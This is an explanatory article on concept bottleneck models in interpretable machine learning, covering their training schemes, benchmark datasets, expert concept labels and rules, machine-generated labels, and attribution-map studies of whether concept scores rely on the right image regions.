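# Expert-Defined Concepts in Concept Bottleneck Models and Their Links to Input Features

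## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, such as whether a knee X-ray shows a bone spur, and then predicts the answer, such as how severe the arthritis is, from those concepts alone. Domain experts choose the concepts, and each training example is labeled for them. CBMs belong to interpretable machine learning, which tries to build models whose predictions a person can follow and check. Their appeal is that a radiologist, for example, can read the predicted concepts in familiar terms and correct any that are wrong.

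Systems with this structure were recognising faces and animals by 2009, but neural networks trained to predict the answer directly from the input soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that works on almost any deep network. The method resizes one layer to have exactly one neuron per concept and adds a training penalty for differences between each neuron's output and its concept's label. The trained model predicts the concepts itself, so new inputs don't need concept labels.

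Koh and colleagues use the example of a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with a model's help. She may want to know whether the model classified the gap between the bones as too narrow. If she sees that a "bone spur" it detected is an artefact of the image, she may also want to know what grade it would give without the spur. An ordinary network gives her no direct way to find out either. Researchers can train a separate small classifier, called a probe, to recover concepts from the network's inner layers. However, Koh and colleagues found that probes recover concepts less accurately than concept bottleneck models do, and a probe gives no clear way to change one concept inside the network without changing others.

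### The two parts and the two standard datasets

Write the input as $x$ (the pixels), the true concept values as a vector $c$ of $k$ numbers, and the task label as $y$. The concept predictor $g$ maps the input to $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ maps those scores to a predicted label, so the whole model is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The input affects the predicted label only through the bottleneck, $g(x)$. A network that predicts concepts and the label separately from shared features has no bottleneck, so editing its concept outputs does not change its predicted label. Concept accuracy measures how well $g(x)$ matches $c$, and task accuracy measures how well $f(g(x))$ matches $y$.

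Koh and colleagues tested the design on two datasets, and much of the later research uses one or both. One contains knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. It has 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients. The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, which Koh and colleagues merged into four levels from 0 to 3. The ten ordinal concepts rate the degree of bone spurs, joint-space narrowing and sclerosis (hardened bone) at particular places in the knee. Radiologists use these signs to assign the grade, so the concepts fit the task unusually well.

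The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers had marked 312 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Koh and colleagues kept 112 of them as binary concepts and gave every photograph of a species the same concept values, which is called class-level labelling. The knee data have instance-level labels, which describe each X-ray separately.

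### Three ways to train it

The training data consist of triples $(x^{(i)}, c^{(i)}, y^{(i)})$. The loss $L_{C_j}$ is a number that grows as the score for concept $j$ moves away from its true value, and $L_Y$ is the corresponding loss for the task label. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, each on true values:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

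The label predictor learns from perfect concept values here, but in use it receives the imperfect scores that $\hat{g}$ produces. Sequential training removes this mismatch. It fits $\hat{g}$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the label predictor on the predicted scores:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big).$$

Joint training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum:

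$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The task loss reaches the concept predictor only in the joint scheme, where it can shift the concept scores in whatever direction helps the final answer. The weight $\lambda$ controls how far the scores can shift. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the concept loss alone determines $g$, as in sequential training.

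Koh and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for the bird task. The bird loss sums over 112 concepts, so even with $\lambda = 0.01$ the concepts have a combined weight of 1.12, compared with 1 for the species.

| Training | Knee grade error (RMSE, grades 0–3) | Species error | Knee concept error (RMSE) | Bird concept error |
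|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | – | – |

RMSE, or root mean square error, measures the typical size of a prediction error. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points under independent or sequential training, and joint training recovered most of that loss. These error rates don't show whether the recovered accuracy comes from better concepts or from something else in the scores.

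### Soft scores, hard scores and interventions

For a binary concept, the concept predictor usually outputs a real number, the logit, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns into a probability. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) calls a model soft if its label predictor takes these probabilities as input, and hard if its label predictor accepts only binary values. The simplest way to get hard scores is to threshold the probabilities at 0.5, so that 0.9 and 0.6 both become 1. Havasi and colleagues instead average the label prediction over the possible binary concept vectors, weighting each vector by its probability. Soft scores usually give better task accuracy, but they allow leakage, in which the exact values of the scores carry extra information about the label.

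An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with a corrected one and recomputes the label. Suppose a linear label predictor classifies arthritis as severe or mild from three soft concept scores. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid. A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is an artefact and sets its score to 0. The numbers below are invented.

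| | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spur | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint space narrowing | 3.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Sclerosis | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −3.5 | | −3.5 |
| Sum | | | 0.6 | | −1.2 |
| Probability of severe arthritis | | | 65% | | 23% |

The correction changes the answer from severe to mild. It lowers the sum by the weight times the change in the score, 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8, and leaves the other two scores unchanged. With hard scores, set to 0 or 1 by a threshold of 0.5, the same knee would start at (1, 1, 0), with a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 82%, and the correction would lower the probability to 38%.

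Correcting a concept's value changes only what happens inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make its arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

In their experiments, the corrections came from the dataset's labels. In the knee task, correcting just two concepts reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird task required a workaround, because its sequential and joint models pass logits to the label predictor, and a true value of 0 or 1 has no obvious logit. Koh and colleagues substituted the 5th or 95th percentile of the logits seen in training, and corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy rose only after they had corrected several groups.

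The benefit of interventions also depended on the training scheme. On both datasets, independently trained models benefited most, probably because their label predictors had learned from true concept values, which interventions supply. A jointly trained knee model with $\lambda$ lowered to 0.01 performed slightly worse when given the true concepts. On the knee dataset, a linear label predictor also benefited less from corrections than the three-layer one, despite similar accuracy beforehand, and Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this.

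Corrections made by people are less reliable than corrections taken from dataset labels. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants in all. In one, people tried to tell two sparrow species apart. They scored 73% unaided, 79% when they saw only the label predicted by a six-concept CBM, 82% when they also saw its concepts and 83% when they could edit those concepts. About a third of those who could edit never did. The rest scored 86%, significantly above the label-only group, though people who choose to edit may be more motivated. In the other study, on phishing emails with vaguer concepts such as "time pressure", editing brought no gain.

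The concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM presented in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), represents each concept by a vector instead of a single numerical score. The network computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. An intervention sets a concept's probability to 0 or 1, so the label predictor receives only one of that concept's two vectors.

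### One readable link and one hidden link

A CBM has two links, from input to concepts and from concepts to label, and they differ greatly in how easily a person can interpret them. The label predictor for the birds is a single linear layer with 112 weights per species. One can see why the model predicted "crow" by multiplying each concept score by its weight and sorting the results, as in the table above. The knee model is less transparent because its three-layer label predictor has about three thousand weights, but it takes only ten inputs, and one can vary each in turn. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) points out that a shallow label predictor lets a user trace a wrong label back to a wrong concept.

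A prediction can be traced back to the concepts but no further. Koh and colleagues computed the score for "black wing" with Inception-v3, an image network with more than twenty million weights, none of which an ornithologist could interpret individually. Each input was a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, or about 268,000 numbers.

Training also doesn't constrain which of those numbers the network uses. The concept loss $L_{C_j}$ compares a score with a label and has no term for which part of the image produced the score. If black wings go together with a certain head shape in the training photographs, a predictor that relies on heads can reach as low a loss as one that relies on wings. Experts set the concept's name and labels, but optimisation determines which image features the network uses to predict it.

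### Three separate questions about a concept

Concept accuracy on held-out examples measures how often the model predicts concepts correctly. It is mostly high, but it should be compared with a baseline. In the bird data, an attribute is absent about nine times out of ten, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time. This makes the trained models' 3.4% error less impressive than it looks. Koh and colleagues also report an F1 score, which leaves out correct "absent" predictions. It is 0.92 out of a possible 1.

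A concept is grounded when its score depends on what a person would use to recognise it. Raman and colleagues make this precise with the local region, the smallest set of input features that suffices to determine the concept. For "red fruit", the local region is the pixels of the fruit. A predictor that detects "red fruit" from the presence of a fruit bowl may be right on nearly every test image even though its score does not depend on the fruit. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set. For a concept that takes up the whole image, every pixel belongs to the local region, so the predictor cannot rely on evidence outside it.

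A concept score can carry information besides the concept, which is called leakage. For example, a score based only on a bird's beak can still reveal the species through the way its decimals vary. A hard score has no decimals to carry this extra information, but it can still depend on the wrong part of the image, which is a failure of locality. Raman and colleagues therefore treat leakage and locality as separate phenomena. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is often necessary when the named concepts do not contain everything the task requires.

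Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) stress in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the usual measures of progress, task accuracy and concept accuracy, leave open the questions about evidence and extra content. They also explain why a user who only wants to make corrections should care about evidence. Suppose the score for "curved beak" tracks the look of the species as a whole. The label predictor then learns to treat that score as a sign of the species. When a user inspects the beak and corrects the score, the label predictor treats the correction as information about the species, although the user meant it to describe the beak.

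## What experts define and what their labels leave open

Experts can contribute knowledge to a concept bottleneck model by choosing the concepts, setting the criteria for calling a concept present, labeling the examples, and sometimes writing logical rules that tie concepts to task labels. The training loss uses only part of this knowledge.

| What people decide | What the training loss receives |
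|---|---|
| Which concepts to include | The number of concept scores |
| When a concept counts as present | Nothing directly; the criteria only affect the labels |
| Whether each example shows the concept | One number per concept and example |
| Which combinations of concepts and labels are possible | A limit on the predicted values, or a penalty for breaking the rule |

For a binary concept, the usual loss is the binary cross-entropy. If $p_j$ is the predicted probability that concept $j$ is present and $c_j$ is its label, then

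$$L_{C_j} = -c_j \log p_j - (1 - c_j)\log(1 - p_j).$$

For a photograph with the label "black wing", $c_j = 1$ and the loss is $-\log p_j$, which is about 0.11 if the network predicts 0.9 and 0.69 if it predicts 0.5. The loss has no term for the wing in the photograph or for the concept's name. If someone swapped the column headings "black wing" and "curved beak" in the label file, training would produce the same network. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that scores for expert-specified concepts did not map to the matching parts of the image.

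### Who labelled what

The knee, bird and chest X-ray datasets each got their labels from a different source. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, with labels for 14 observations such as fracture and pneumonia.

| | Knee X-rays (OAI) | Bird photographs (CUB) | Chest X-rays (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vocabulary | Clinical signs of osteoarthritis | Online bird identification tool | Common findings in radiology reports |
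| Source of the training labels | Radiologists reading X-rays | Crowdworkers, then a majority vote per species | Software reading radiologists' reports |
| Source of the test labels | As in training | As in training | Radiologists reading X-rays |
| Type of label | Instance-level | Class-level | Instance-level |

The knee labels come closest to what people usually mean by expert annotation. Radiologists assessed 18 signs in addition to the overall grade. Two of them read each X-ray for joint-space narrowing, and an adjudication procedure resolved disagreements about the direction of change between visits. A single reader assessed all the other signs, so eight of the ten concepts in Koh and colleagues' model are based on one person's reading.

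Some of these labels were filled in without an observation. Except for joint-space narrowing, the Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed the signs only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers and set the values to zero. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean that a radiologist found none or that nobody looked. Filling in zeros also gave most knees of grade 0 and grade 1 the same concept values, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

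They then dropped eight signs, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The network had too few positive examples to learn these signs, and including them made the predicted grades less accurate. They also truncated fractional values such as 1.2, which radiologists had used to record progression over time. A single X-ray doesn't show progression, so the network could not have learned to predict it.

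*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, takes 312 attributes in 28 groups from an online bird identification tool. The belly colour group has 15 options. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each photograph. Each label came from one worker who was not a birding expert. The options also overlap, and Koh and colleagues note that one worker might call a belly red while another might call it rufous, a reddish brown.

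To reduce this noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph received it. They then removed attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112. The whole dataset therefore has 200 × 112 = 22,400 separate concept values, compared with about 1.3 million if each photograph had its own. Wah and colleagues also had five workers mark the positions of 15 body parts in every photograph, but the standard concept loss does not use these positions.

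CheXpert's training labels describe what a radiologist wrote about an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed 1,000 reports to check which observations software could extract. The team then chose 14 observations based on how common and clinically relevant they were, and several radiologists listed phrases that refer to them. The software searches the summary section of a report for these phrases and applies grammatical rules to detect negation and doubt. It labels an observation positive if at least one mention is positive, "uncertain" if no mention is positive but at least one is doubtful, and negative if every mention is negative. If the summary doesn't mention the observation, the label stays blank.

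Irvin and colleagues compared the software with two radiologists' reading of another 1,000 reports. Its average F1 score was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for detecting negation and 0.77 for detecting uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty comes from the reports themselves. For example, "heart size is stable" could describe a normal heart or one that was already enlarged.

A concept predictor with binary outputs needs a 0 or a 1 in place of these uncertain and blank labels. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) used 13 of the observations as concepts and "no finding" as the task label, and counted uncertain labels as present and blank ones as absent. Irvin and colleagues report 15,658 uncertain labels and 4,576 positive ones for pneumonia, so under this conversion more than three quarters of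 the "pneumonia present" labels come from a hedged sentence.

Irvin and colleagues found that the choice of conversion affects accuracy in ordinary networks. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting uncertain labels as present gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting them as absent gave 0.811. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, counting them as present gave 0.899 and counting them as absent gave 0.932, though this difference was not significant. Reports often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the software marks as uncertain for both, but radiologists who looked at the X-rays often decided on atelectasis.

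Such radiologists supplied the labels for evaluation. Three labelled 200 validation examinations, and eight labelled 500 test examinations. For the test set, the majority vote of five radiologists set the reference answer, and the other three served as a comparison. Concept accuracy on this test set therefore measures how often a model trained on labels from report text agrees with people who judged images. A mismatch may come from the network's mistake or from the difference between the two kinds of label.

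### A concept marked present but not visible

Class-level labels fit some tasks perfectly. Furby and colleagues give the example of single playing cards, where every image in the class "two of hearts" shows a two and a heart. A poker hand such as three of a kind can consist of many different cards, so its concepts need instance-level labels. Class-level labels mostly fit bird species. Most crows look alike, for example, but Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions when body parts are hidden or when birds differ by sex or age.

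If a crow's wings are hidden behind a branch in a photograph, its class-level label for "black wings" is still 1, so the loss is $-\log p_j$ and falls only if the score $p_j$ rises. The photograph contains no wing pixels, so the network can raise the score only by using something else, such as the head or the bird's outline. An instance-level label could be 0 for this photograph, and the loss would then not reward raising the score.

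The bird dataset records whether each attribute is visible. Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training but used it in their intervention experiments, where they set hidden attributes to 0 regardless of the species label. So the crow's hidden wings are treated as black during training but as not black when someone corrects the model.

### When annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree about what a concept covers before anyone looks at an example. *CUICurate* (2026), which presents a tool for compiling lists of clinical terms, measured this disagreement for five medical concepts by having two annotators decide which codes from a large medical vocabulary belonged to each. For chronic heart failure, one included 161 of 1,835 candidates and the other 410. They agreed on 82% of the candidates, but mostly because both excluded most of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance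 agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.35. It was 0.39 for poor mobility and 0.87 for ischaemic stroke. The phrase list behind CheXpert required the same kind of decision, although the annotators in *CUICurate* were not labelling data for a concept bottleneck model.

Experts also disagree about individual images. Irvin and colleagues tested their network on five findings. On three of them, it did better than each of three radiologists, but not better than their majority vote. In one X-ray that showed fluid in the lungs, two radiologists called it absent or unlikely.

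Majority voting removes this disagreement from the labels. A vote of three to two among radiologists gives the same label as a vote of five to none, and "black wings" is set to 1 for a species whether 51% or 100% of its photographs had that label. The loss then penalises a score near 0.5 equally in both cases, although such a score would be reasonable when the majority is narrow.

### What expert rules constrain

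The ordinary concept loss adds up a separate term for each concept. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ignores that some concepts exclude each other. Experts often know such relations and which combinations of concepts imply which label.

Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, build expert rules into the network's last layer. Their toy example has two species (the red-headed woodpecker and the European green woodpecker), two head colors (red and green) and three bill shapes (chisel, dagger and all-purpose), which give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. An expert supplies the rule that a bird with a red head and a dagger or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. This rule excludes two combinations, the green woodpeckers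 with a red head and either of those bills.

In the simplest version, the network first gives each combination $k$ a probability $\hat{\pi}_k$. Let $u_k$ be 1 if the rule allows the combination and 0 if it does not. The layer then computes

$$\pi_k = \frac{u_k\,\hat{\pi}_k}{\sum_m u_m\,\hat{\pi}_m},$$

and adds up the relevant $\pi_k$ to get the probability of each concept value and each species. The excluded combinations have zero probability for every possible image. A more common method adds a penalty to the loss whenever a prediction breaks a rule. Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko (2024), in *FI-CBL*, note that a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out.

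Listing every combination soon becomes impossible. The 112 binary bird attributes alone have $2^{112}$, or about $5 \times 10^{33}$. Konstantinov and Utkin therefore also translate rules into inequalities. The woodpecker rule is equivalent to the statement that the bird is a red-headed woodpecker, or has a green head, or has a chisel bill. At least one of the three must hold, so

$$P(\text{red-headed woodpecker}) + P(\text{green head}) + P(\text{chisel bill}) \geq 1.$$

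If the network predicts 0.1 for a green head and 0.2 for a chisel bill, the layer must give the red-headed woodpecker at least 0.7.

Rules are most useful when labels are missing. In one synthetic experiment, Konstantinov and Utkin trained a network without any task labels, and it recovered them from the concepts and the rule. In another, the task was to classify white and blue handwritten digits by a rule about colour and parity. Providing the rule helped when few images had labels, but the advantage almost disappeared once half of them did. These networks are not strict concept bottleneck models, because they predict the label alongside the concepts from shared features.

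The rules refer to heads, bills and species, not to pixels, so they do not directly constrain the link between input and concept. A concept predictor that detects "red head" from the trees behind the bird can satisfy the same rules as one that uses the head itself. A rule can still affect the link indirectly. If the species label is known, the rule may exclude some concept values for that image, and the network may learn different features to predict the remaining ones, but nothing ensures that these features belong to the head.

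*FI-CBL* works more closely with images by cutting them into patches, grouping similar patches, and counting how often each group occurs in images with a given concept. Groups that occur mostly in images with the concept can show where it might be. Utkin and colleagues use expert rules to adjust the resulting probabilities, but the location information comes from the counts. Because the labels describe whole images, a background patch that often accompanies the concept would also count as evidence for it.

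### Vocabularies and labels from other models

Labelling by hand is expensive, so many researchers now use other models for part of the work. A large language model can propose the concepts, and a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can supply the labels. When labels are produced this way, the wording of a concept affects training. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, converts an image and a phrase into vectors and measures how similar they are. Some methods train the concept predictor to reproduce this similarity, and others use the similarity directly as input to the label predictor.

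Whether experts should still choose the vocabulary depends partly on how it will be used. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) uses phrases chosen under radiologists' direct guidance as its model's concepts, on the grounds that the clinical usefulness of machine-generated concepts is unclear. Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*, also prefer expert concepts, because a short list is easier to check and because experts choose things that are visible in the image. The second reason doesn't always hold, since the human-made vocabulary of one of their own datasets, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), includes "smelly", which isn't visible in an image.

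An expert vocabulary can also be too small to distinguish similar classes. Selvaraj and colleagues found that their model misclassified 27 of 30 test photographs of California gulls, often as western gulls, and that even the human concept labels for the two species were nearly identical. They added 128 concepts from a language model's list, 32 for each of four easily confused species, and the errors on California gulls fell to 14.

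In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) use recurring patterns from the inner layers of a trained network as concepts, instead of a predefined vocabulary. The resulting model identified 74.6% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 76.7% for the original network. But its concepts start out as numbered patterns, and someone then has to work out what each one means.

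Selvaraj and colleagues compared CLIP's similarity scores with human concept labels on three datasets, then trained an extra layer on a few human labels per class.

| Dataset | Concepts | Task accuracy, CLIP only | Concept accuracy, CLIP only | Task accuracy with human labels | Concept accuracy with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 75.8% | 24.4% | 81.5% | 63.5% |
| RIVAL (objects and animals) | 18 | 95.6% | 58.9% | 98.5% | 77.5% |
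| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 90.1% | 49.0% | 93.2% | 81.1% |

CLIP tended to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. For one red bird, its highest-scoring concepts included a red eye and a red wing, and after the additional training they included a black eye and a black wing. The concept accuracies can be compared within this study, but not with the 3.4% concept error that Koh and colleagues report, which is low partly because most of their attributes are absent from any given bird.

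The training used 0.1% of the available human labels for RIVAL and 1.4% for AwA2, but 30% for the bird images. It also pushed images of the same class towards the same concept scores, which suits class-level labels and may account for part of the improvement. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) likewise proposes adding a small number of human annotations, because vision-language models can give erratic answers.

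In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same human-made vocabulary to isolate the effect of the labels. They tested three labellers: CLIP, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a small version of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Precision is the share of a labeller's "present" answers that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of truly present concepts that it finds. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

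| Labeller | Synthetic shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labelling models did worst on the simplest images, which were computer-generated shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these shapes look too different from the images the models had learned from. They chose small models to limit the computing needed and expected larger ones to do better, so their results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would label the same images.

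Poor labels often had little effect on task accuracy. On the birds, a model trained on CLIP's similarity scores had almost the same F1 score for species as one trained on human labels (0.68 versus 0.69), although its average concept AUC was far lower (0.25 versus 0.91). A model trained on Grounding DINO's labels had a much higher concept AUC than the CLIP model, at 0.79, but a lower species F1 score, at 0.60. Several of the average AUCs in this study are below 0.5, the value for random guessing, so the differences between models are better evidence than the exact values.

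Debole and colleagues call the reference labels expert annotations, but crowdworkers originally provided the bird labels. Their study, like that of Selvaraj and colleagues on the same birds, therefore compares machines with people in general more than with experts.

*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares labels from a language model with labels from clinical experts. The paper concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, and its concepts include labels from the language model. The researchers checked three of these against expert labels because checking all of them was infeasible. The F1 score was 0.71 for pneumonia and 0.67 for cardiac failure, with recall above 0.9 for both. These figures imply low precision, with at least 40% of the positive labels for pneumonia and nearly half of those for cardiac failure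 wrong by the experts' standard.

Some machine-labelling methods record which images have not been checked for a concept. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model examines grids of 25 images and marks whether each image shows a given concept, producing about 1,000 labelled images per concept. All other images receive a third value, "not annotated", whereas the knee data record unexamined signs as absent.

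## Tracing a concept to pixels with attribution maps

Researchers have to examine the trained network to see which pixels a concept score depends on, because neither the concept loss nor expert rules determine this. Their most common tool is the attribution map, also called a saliency map, which gives every pixel a number for its contribution to one score. The concept "black wing" is probably grounded if its map is brightest on the wing, and probably not if the map is brightest on the head or on a branch.

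### How to compute a map for one concept

To make a map, we run an image through the concept predictor, pick one output $g_j(x)$, such as the score for "black wing", and work backwards from it to the pixels. The simplest method computes the gradient $\partial g_j / \partial x_i$, which measures how much the score would change if pixel value $x_i$ changed slightly.

Gradients can miss pixels that matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0. Similarly, if the wing pixels have pushed the probability of "black wing" close to 1, small changes to those pixels barely affect it.

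Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, to the real image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by $2 - 0$ gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $g_j(x) - g_j(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points on the path. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives the formula for this sum. Sundararajan and colleagues say the calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network.

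Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a completely black pixel has an attribution of zero when the baseline is black, no matter how the network uses it. A well-grounded detector of black wings could therefore produce a map with no attribution on the wing. A different baseline, such as random noise, avoids this.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no gradients. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and distribute it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Suppose neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, and neuron $i$ in the layer below has activation $a_i$ and is connected to it with weight $w_{ik}$. Neuron $i$ then receives

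$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds into. For example, if $R_k = 0.9$ and two neurons contributed 3 and −1 to neuron $k$, they receive 1.35 and −0.45. These still add up to 0.9, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the relevances become huge. A common remedy is to add to the denominator a constant with the same sign as the sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this remedy to tissue images. Other variants treat positive and negative contributions differently, and users often combine several rules in one network. The resulting map depends on these choices. Sundararajan and colleagues also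 point out that two networks that compute the same function can get different relevance maps if their internal wiring differs, which doesn't happen with Integrated Gradients.

Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops before it reaches the pixels. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer consists of many feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the concept score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

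$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Negative values become zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the concept. The map is also coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells in the example networks used by Selvaraju and colleagues. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell corresponds to a patch 16 pixels wide, so a small bird's eye and beak could easily share a cell.

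To get sharper pictures, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it passes gradients back through the network. They call the product Guided Grad-CAM.

### Maps for wings and legs

Margeloiu and colleagues applied three of these gradient methods to concept bottleneck models trained on the bird photographs: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients with a noise baseline, and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Because the bird data split "wing pattern" into separate binary concepts, the researchers made one map each for solid, spotted and striped wings and averaged the three. The averaged map covered the entire bird. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg.

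Their additional examples, which include bill shape, are training images on which the models had predicted the concept correctly. Those maps also fell largely outside the relevant part, so wrong predictions don't explain this.

Margeloiu and colleagues compared joint training with independent training, which shields the concept predictor from the task loss. The maps missed the right parts under both, so independent training did not fix the link between inputs and concepts. It did keep extra label information out of the scores in a separate experiment with one-concept models. However, the evidence from the maps consists of a small number of example images, and the researchers suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

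Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the test with layer-wise relevance propagation on four models (one independent, one sequential and two joint). Between 95% and 97% of the models' concept predictions were correct. Under every training method, relevance spread over most of the bird, and the eye stood out most often. For one photograph of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" looked alike, and the scores were almost identical (0.997 and 0.998). Furby and colleagues infer that the models probably predicted different concepts from the same features.

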